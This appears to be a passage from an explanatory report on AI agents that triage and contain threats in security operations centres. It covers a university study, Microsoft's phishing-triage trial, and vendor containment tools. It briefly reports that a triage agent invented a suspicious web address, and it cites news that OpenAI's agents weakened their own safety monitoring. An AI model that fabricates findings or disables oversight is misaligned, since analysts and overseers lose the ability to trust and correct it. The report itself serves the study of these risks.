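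The opposite attack exploits the agent's strictness. Suppose the agent disables any account that logs in from a new country without a travel booking. Someone who has bought 200 stolen passwords could lock out 200 employees on payday by logging in from abroad. Making the agent less predictable would do little to prevent this. An hourly limit like the one in the laptop requirement would help, as would requiring the agent to have evidence that an outsider can't easily produce. But an intruder can use up the limit on decoys before attacking the machine they want, so once the agent reaches its limit, it should page a human about every further case.

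Secrecy helps against both attacks, but a SOC shouldn't depend on it. Prompts leak, employees leave, and an attacker may be able to buy the same commercial agent and test it privately.

### Random to the attacker, known to the operator

Researchers have studied this problem for years with security games, mathematical models of a defender who can't protect everything and an attacker who chooses a target. The defender picks a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each option, and then draws one at random with those probabilities. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who watches guards long enough to learn how often they visit a place but still can't be sure whether they will be there at a given hour.

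Suppose a SOC has time for one deep search each night, of either the finance server or the customer database. An undetected intruder would cause $300,000 of damage on the finance server or $150,000 on the database, and searching the system the intruder is in prevents all of it. If the SOC always searches the finance server, an attacker who knows this will choose the database and cause $150,000 of damage.

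Now let the SOC search the finance server with probability q and the database otherwise. The expected damage is

300,000 × (1 − q) if the intruder attacks the finance server, and

150,000 × q if the intruder attacks the database.

The SOC does best when the expected damage is the same whichever system the intruder picks. This happens at q = 2/3, where it is $100,000. Even an intruder who knows the exact probabilities cannot expect to do more damage.

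| Policy | What the attacker knows | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always search the finance server | The policy | $150,000 |
| Choose by a fair coin toss | The odds | $150,000 |
| Finance server two nights in three, at random | The odds | $100,000 |
| Finance server two nights in three, at random | Tonight's choice | $200,000 |

The coin toss is no better than the fixed policy, so randomness helps only with the right odds. An agent that varies because of sampling or rounding isn't following a mixed strategy in any useful sense, since nobody chose or knows its odds. The last row shows why the SOC must keep each night's choice secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves more generally that randomizing can't beat the best fixed choice if the attacker sees the draw before acting.

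This policy is still predictable for the operator, because the written rule lists the two possible searches and gives how often each will happen. A random number generator picks the search, and the software saves the choice in a protected record so an auditor can later check whether the SOC followed the rule.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applies the same idea to alerts. The defender chooses at random among policies that set how many alerts of each type to investigate. A simpler version is to have analysts review a random 10% of the alerts that the agent closes. If an intruder sets off 20 alerts that the agent closes, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that an analyst will review at least one. That chance is the same even if the agent closes all 20 for the same bad reason. Containment decisions should not be randomized, because a company can't reasonably justify disabling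 an employee's account by chance.

The models rely on many assumptions about attackers. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who acts every day can build a reputation for a particular mixed strategy, but only if attackers watch before they strike. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that researchers usually model malware in computer networks as moving at the same time as the defender, without observing the defender first. In the two-server example, the best odds are the same whether or not the attacker watches first, because the attacker gains exactly what the company loses. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that this also holds in some, but not all, games where the two sides value targets differently. The damage estimates are probably a bigger weakness in practice, because the odds depend on them and few companies have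 good ones.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The most detailed evidence on adaptation in daily work comes from researchers at the University of South Florida. Two doctoral students worked as tier-1 analysts in a large university's SOC during a 14-month study and built an agent called the Companion. It reads a ticket, searches the logs, looks up addresses and devices, and drafts a report. It ran on local models, mostly the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash. It could only call a fixed set of read-only tools, so a bad run wasted some time but couldn't change anything on the network.

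Analysts could rewrite the Companion's system prompt themselves, save several named versions and switch between them. The prompt set the order of the searches, the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry and the layout of the report. The software saved the prompt version, the model, the tool calls and the raw results for every run, so the agent's behavior could change from one ticket to the next and there would still be a good record of what had changed.

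Banstola and colleagues analyzed 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the Companion between April 29 and July 31, 2026. The analysts reused all or part of the draft text in 98 tickets (91%), but were less willing to accept the Companion's judgment.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
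| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The verdicts matched on 72 tickets (67%), and analysts kept the Companion's recommendation on 74 (69%). Many of the disagreements came from local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. These tunnels would look suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew that students often set them up. Some of these counts combine the study's published totals.

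In the seven outright conflicts, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The researchers count one as a clear error, in which the Companion reported malware from the alert's reference links as if it were on the machine. They regard the other six as judgment calls.

Analysts never overruled any of the 38 benign verdicts in the first row of the table, which deserves more attention than the conflicts. All 38 may have been right, but nobody investigated them independently, and the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided. Even if every one was correct, the upper bound on the error rate under the 3/n rule would be about 8%.

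The logs also recorded smaller failures. On 12 tickets, analysts had to add details about a device, user or network traffic that the tools had missed. Five drafts contained leftover text from the prompt. Two tool calls were invalid, and both produced visible errors. On one ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

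Analysts seem to have become more willing to use the Companion because it gave them evidence that the model couldn't have written. At first they were reluctant, even when its text was accurate. Use rose sharply after the researchers had the software attach screenshots of each source it consulted. Only three tickets preceded the change, so the comparison is weak, but analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of later tickets.

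Analysts also reused more of the draft when they had written the prompt themselves. Median text similarity between the draft and the final report was 98.2% on the 55 tickets with a personal prompt and 69.8% on the 38 with the original prompt. A report written from scratch still scores about 50% because it covers the same incident. The difference doesn't show that personal prompts made the investigations better, because an analyst who specifies the layout will have less to rewrite, and the most enthusiastic users may also have been the ones who wrote prompts.

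Other limits make the results hard to generalize. The study took place at one university, where managers gave access only to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to try. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers built the tool they were evaluating and changed it during the study. Their estimate that it saved 30% to 50% of the time per ticket relies on analysts' guesses about how long the work takes by hand.

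The study didn't test whether the same ticket would get the same verdict under different analysts' prompts. If one analyst's prompt tells the agent to stop after a clean address lookup and another's tells it to check the session logs too, the verdict on the finance login could depend on which analyst is on shift. Saving every version of the prompts would let an auditor detect such differences afterwards. To prevent them, a SOC could keep the required checks in code, let analysts edit only the order of the searches and the layout of the report, and run the replay set on every new prompt before anyone uses it on a live alert.

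## What have deployments of automated triage and response shown?

The University of South Florida's agent could only read logs and draft reports. Other tools already in use close alerts, lock accounts or cut machines off from the network, and the public evidence is weakest for the tools with the most power to act.

| Type of evidence | Tools that advise | Tools that close alerts | Tools that contain threats |
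|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | A randomized trial with 167 analysts | A calculation from the same trial | None found |
| Operators' measurements | Comparisons with analysts' verdicts in two SOCs | None found | None found |
| Vendors' figures | Attacks that other alerts had missed | Share of alerts handled | Precision and response times |
| Incident reports | An invented web address in a draft report | None found | Locked accounts, disconnected machines, stopped software |

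Wrongly closed alerts usually go unnoticed, so the lack of incident reports about them doesn't show that they are rare. The table leaves out benchmarks such as SIR-Bench, which test agents on prepared cases instead of in a working SOC.

### A randomized trial of phishing triage

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, most of which turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts these reports. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how it affected 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and Bono paid bonuses for speed and accuracy. He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

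- A control group of 52 received the emails in random order, with no help from the agent.
- A "blind" group of 59 received the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
- An "aware" group of 56 received them in the same kind of order and also saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email.

The emails came from a collection of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would handle them. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 to "not malicious" and attached the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless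 verdicts were correct, which was true of the verdicts in the queue.

In normal use, the product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the emails the product left open. The table assumes that about 12% of emails are malicious, as in the full collection.

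| | Control group | With a perfect agent | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails caught (recall) | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| "Malicious" verdicts that were right (precision) | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Malicious emails found per analyst minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The trial's headline 6.5-fold gain in speed assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but a sample that small is consistent with missing up to 24% of them in general. Bono reports that 80% is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples, so the fivefold gain is more realistic.

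Most of the gain came from not reading harmless emails. When aware analysts judged the whole queue, they took about 50 minutes and the control group took 57, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but its per-email figures add up only if the times are in minutes.) The agent did change how analysts spent their time, since the aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email.

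The effect on missed attacks is less clear. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team catches 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%. The control group caught 79%. Bono found no statistically significant difference and concludes that the extra speed does not reduce protection, but the trial was too small to support that. After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence range from about 15 points worse to 8 points better, whereas the paper had suggested a change of no more than 3 points as a reasonable standard.

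### Missed attacks after a wrong "harmless" verdict

The planted errors show how much analysts relied on the agent.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who got it wrong | Control analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

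A false "malicious" verdict had little apparent effect on analysts. About half of the aware group wrongly confirmed it, but the control group did almost as badly on the same kind of email without seeing any verdict. A false "harmless" verdict had a much larger effect (p = 0.001).

The Russian-language article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) reports that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without it. The original source is probably the Microsoft trial, where the miss rates of 46% and 17% differ by a factor of 2.7, but the similar ratio doesn't prove the connection. With one such email per analyst, those rates correspond to about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.2.

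"Three times as many attacks" applies only to malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, which were one of the five malicious emails in each queue. Aware analysts did slightly better than the control group on the other four, so the agent changed which attacks analysts missed but barely changed how many. Aware analysts missed an average of 0.94 of the five malicious emails (4 × 0.12 + 0.46), while the control group missed 0.89.

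A "harmless" verdict seems to have made analysts slower to call an email malicious, whether or not it was. One way to check this is with d′, a measure of how well people distinguish two categories:

d′ = z(share of malicious emails called malicious) − z(share of harmless emails called malicious)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For emails that the agent had called harmless, d′ is z(0.54) − z(0.14), or about 1.2, for the aware group and z(0.83) − z(0.35), or about 1.3, for the control group. The two groups were almost equally good at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but the aware group needed more evidence before calling one malicious.

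Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review the agent's harmless verdicts at all, because they would mostly agree with the agent. However, aware analysts caught 54% of the planted errors, and automatic closure would catch none. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It would close 24 of the malicious emails. An analyst would need about 26 hours to read all 880 closed emails, and would catch 13 of the 24 but wrongly flag about 120 harmless ones. Many companies would reasonably decide that catching a phishing email isn't worth two hours of an analyst's time. They might decide differently for the finance login, where one missed attack could be far more expensive.

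A random sample of the closed alerts would be cheaper to review, provided the reviewers don't see the agent's verdict.

The trial may exaggerate overreliance because Bono made sure that the false explanations didn't obviously conflict with the emails, whereas a real mistake might come with a visibly weak explanation. It may also understate overreliance, because the analysts had used the agent for less than an hour and knew its error rates. Someone who has seen it get hundreds of alerts right may check less carefully. Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product. The verdicts were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how often the agent would give a different verdict on a rerun.

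### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

The software company Elastic uses AI agents to investigate alerts in its own SOC. At first, the agents' verdicts were correct about 60% of the time, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than investigating the alert from scratch. Elastic then raised accuracy to 92% without changing the model.

It did this mainly by giving the agents more information:

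- The investigation guide for the detection rule that raised the alert. Elastic's engineers write these guides, sometimes with separate instructions for the AI.
- Details about the employee from the company's personnel system, such as whether they joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90.
- Analysts' verdicts and notes on cases from the same rule over the past 30 days, including cases where the AI had been wrong.

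Ordinary code collects this information with fixed queries. One agent looks for patterns in past cases, a second runs further searches and reaches a verdict, and a third writes the summary. Only the second agent has tools. For the finance login, it might learn that the accountant has just joined the company and that analysts closed the last five alerts from that rule as business travel.

Elastic's account is evidence that missing local knowledge, and not only a weak model, can cause wrong verdicts. The University of South Florida's analysts often disagreed with their agent for similar reasons. But Elastic made several changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Elastic also doesn't report the number of cases or separate missed attacks from false alarms.

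That separation matters because most alerts are harmless. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" would be right on 96% of those alerts but would miss both real problems.

Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. Analysts can see the AI's verdict before they choose, and a button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct" fills in the notes and closes the case with one click. Disagreeing takes more work. If analysts accepted 46% of wrong verdicts, the rate for planted "harmless" errors in Microsoft's trial, and never rejected a correct one, a true accuracy of 85% would appear as 92%:

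0.85 + (0.15 × 0.46) ≈ 0.92

This is only an illustration. Analysts may also reject correct verdicts, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Some of the rise could still come from analysts paying attention to the summaries again and agreeing with them more often.

The cases analysts close also become evidence for later verdicts, because Elastic instructs its pattern-finding agent to treat the analyst's verdict as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict with one click, the agents can repeat the mistake, and the dashboard will count both verdicts as correct. An independent review of a sample of closed cases would stop mistakes from being reinforced this way.

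Elastic doesn't report how often its agents reach the same verdict when rerun on the same alert. It does rerun them whenever a new alert joins an open case, and it updates the summary if the verdict changes. But new evidence could cause those changes, so they wouldn't measure outcome consistency.

### Workload and satisfaction

Many published figures for triage agents don't measure whether the agents' verdicts are correct. *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's triage agent takes on about 80% of alerts in Defender, the company's suite of security products. This figure measures workload rather than accuracy, since an agent could reach 100% by closing every alert without examining it.

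Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026) covers another Microsoft agent, which has searched for hidden attacks in tens of thousands of customer networks since February. Over 120 days, it found attack activity that existing alerts had missed. This result is more useful than a workload figure, but Microsoft collected the data itself, and the discoveries don't show how many attacks both the alerts and the agent missed.

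Analysts' opinions can't replace checking the results either. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* describes a study whose participants generally found AI tools efficient and helpful. The aware analysts in Microsoft's trial might well have agreed, including those who missed the planted attack.

### Containment without approval

Several commercial products can contain threats without waiting for a human. Not all of them use a language model to make the decision, but as with a containment agent, a wrong action can stop legitimate work.

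| | Microsoft attack disruption | Darktrace autonomous response | Blackpoint AI SOC Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Signals from several products that point to one attack | Unusual activity on the company's network | Suspicious account activity above a confidence threshold |
| What it can do | Contain or isolate devices, disable or contain users | Block some or all of a device's traffic, or quarantine it | Suspend an account, reset its password, end its sessions |
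| What customers can limit | Users, device groups and network addresses | Times, devices and types of event | Not stated |
| Role of humans | Can undo every action | Can approve actions first, if the customer chooses | Handle cases outside the threshold |
| Published accuracy | At least 99% precision | None found | None |

Microsoft's attack-disruption system combines evidence from email, devices, user accounts and applications before it acts. It uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, but Microsoft doesn't describe it as one language model choosing its own steps. Some of its actions are narrower than usual. For example, it can "contain" an account by blocking it from reaching protected machines while leaving it enabled elsewhere.

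The 99% precision figure is the most informative accuracy claim from any of the three vendors. Precision is the share of detections that are real attacks, so at most one detection in 100 should be false. That is hard to achieve in a real queue, where harmless alerts vastly outnumber attacks.

However, precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses or whether it contains the right machine. A detector can correctly identify an attack while the response cuts off an uninvolved server. Microsoft bases the figure on its own production data and classifications. It tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually, but it keeps changing the models, so a customer can't assume that last month's results apply to the current version.

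Customers can exclude accounts, network addresses and groups of devices from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because an excluded machine gets less protection. Customers can also choose intermediate settings for device groups that require approval for some repairs. They have to open a support case to turn off attack disruption completely. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how staff can release a device or re-enable an account after they finish investigating.

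Microsoft was initially more cautious about important machines. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, which covers an early version, reports that key systems were off limits because wrongly isolating one could be as disruptive as an attack. Microsoft's current documentation describes special blocking methods for critical machines, meant to stop an attack from spreading without halting work.

Darktrace's system learns what is normal for a company and reacts to unusual activity. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the system may begin with a mild restriction and use stronger ones if the attacker changes tactics. In "human confirmation mode", it only proposes actions. Darktrace reports that many customers start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Darktrace also says AAA Washington used the mode to judge the system's recommendations before letting it act.

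A few good weeks in a parallel run may include no serious attack, and a trial in March won't show how the system reacts to the finance team's year-end work.

Waiting for approval can also give an attack time to succeed. Darktrace describes an XorDDoS malware infection in the early hours of the morning, when the customer had the response system in human confirmation mode. The attack succeeded, and Darktrace argues that autonomous response would have prevented it entirely. That may be true, but a vendor has good reason to publish this case and much less reason to publish one where a human stopped the system from blocking a legitimate server.

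Blackpoint Cyber released its agent on July 8, 2026 for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to the company's *The Clock Is Ticking*, the agent acts on suspicious logins, suspicious email-forwarding rules and similar signs when its confidence is high enough. It passes other cases to an analyst, along with its reasoning. It could therefore lock out the traveling accountant if it was confident enough that the login was malicious.

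Blackpoint reports an average containment time of under two minutes and a fastest time of 21 seconds, but these times don't show how often the agent suspends the wrong account. Before release, the company ran the agent alongside analysts until its recommendations "consistently matched" theirs. It does not state how many cases it used or what rate of agreement it required.

Blackpoint Cyber has described its training data inconsistently. It referred to millions of protected accounts and thousands of breaches in its product announcement, but to nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches in a press release the same day (Blackpoint Cyber, 2026).

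The agent also retrains on analysts' decisions with every incident. This may help it adapt, but a customer who tests the agent in July could have a different one in August. To apply the update test, a SOC would need Blackpoint to identify each version and let customers test it before release.

### When automated response disrupted legitimate work

In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, a service that manages logins for many companies, locked out legitimate users after falsely reporting that their passwords had leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that many administrators blamed a new leak-detection feature. According to SOCRadar, Microsoft found that it had mistakenly logged short-lived login tokens instead of only information about them, and that invalidating those tokens triggered the alerts and lockouts.

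Microsoft stated that the lockouts affected a small percentage of users between 4:00 and 9:00 UTC on Sunday, April 20. But *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) gives a first-hand account of a lockout on Saturday morning, so Microsoft's time window may be incomplete. Changing the password, which had probably never leaked, fixed that lockout.

The IT services company Mechdyne describes a false alarm that spread from one security product to another. On New Year's Day, a Microsoft update wrongly identified a legitimate file from N-able, a maker of IT management software, as a threat. In the networks Mechdyne manages, SentinelOne reacted to the update by quarantining the file and blocking all traffic to and from the affected devices. Like the CrowdStrike outage, the incident began with a routine vendor update. Because SentinelOne was reacting to Microsoft's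 update, the two products' agreement did not independently confirm a threat.

SentinelOne also stopped a program that a LevelBlue customer considered critical to its business. The software had run on the same server for months under the SOC's monitoring. The customer had a record of the action and asked the next morning why SentinelOne had suddenly classified the software as malicious. LevelBlue's analysts couldn't give a specific answer because SentinelOne keeps its decision logic secret.

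None of these accounts mentions a language model. The Entra lockouts came from a logging error and the N-able incident from a faulty update, while the cause of LevelBlue's case is unknown. Replacing a language model with conventional software would therefore not prevent wrongful containment. Consistent behavior would not have helped in the N-able incident, because the same wrong verdict could affect every machine that had the file. A limit on how many machines the software could isolate per hour would have helped more.

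There is too little evidence to conclude that language-model agents are safer at containment. Few SOCs give them much power, so they have had fewer opportunities to make serious mistakes, and companies may not publish those that happen. Agents can also fail in less familiar ways. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

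### How much authority SOCs give their agents

The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, described in Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*. The research firm ViB ran the survey for a company that sells an AI SOC platform, so it isn't independent. Forty percent of respondents used AI in their SOC, and they reported the following limits on what it could do.

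| Authority given to AI | Share of teams that use it |
|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% |
| Recommends actions that a human carries out | 44% |
| Carries out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Carries out low- and medium-risk actions | 13% |

Only about 100 respondents were already using AI, so the 13% in the last row represents about 13 people. The true share among similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Respondents also used their own definitions of risk, so isolating a laptop might count as low-risk at one company and medium-risk at another.

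In 57% of the teams, a human reviewed every verdict before closure. Others checked only a sample, and 5% had no formal checks. Reviewers can still miss the agent's errors. In Microsoft's trial, aware analysts reviewed every email but missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had labeled harmless. Teams may also mean different things by "review", from a full investigation to a click on a button.

Only 30% of teams reported that the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time, while 44% reported agreement of 70% to 89% and 22% reported 50% to 69%. These figures are respondents' estimates, not measurements from stored cases, and agreement doesn't prove that either the AI or the analysts were right.

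Surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, are more independent of the companies that sell these agents. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners in the SANS 2026 AI survey saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats. Vectra AI puts the 2025 figure at 45%. The common complaints were false alarms, difficulty with new threats, and confident but wrong answers.

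This increase may have occurred because more teams moved from demonstrations to daily use, where mistakes are easier to notice, rather than because the tools got worse. The survey covered AI in security generally, not just agents. Practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real.

Estimates of AI adoption in SOCs depend heavily on what they count. In a separate SANS survey, 79% of SOCs used some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. The research firm Gartner, which counts only agents that act autonomously, estimated in June 2026 that they had reached 1% to 5% of their potential market.

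Respondents to the ViB survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% reported that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved important. Giving these uninvestigated alerts to an agent could be an improvement even if it misses some attacks, provided the team doesn't treat an alert the agent has closed as proof that nothing happened.

In a survey by the security company Rapid7, 41% of respondents worried about relying on AI too much, although 92% thought that AI enhanced analysts' work rather than replacing them. Some teams have given their production agents less autonomy. Vectra AI cites engineers at a large online platform who said at the 2026 Black Hat conference that they had replaced unconstrained autonomy with a more limited design.
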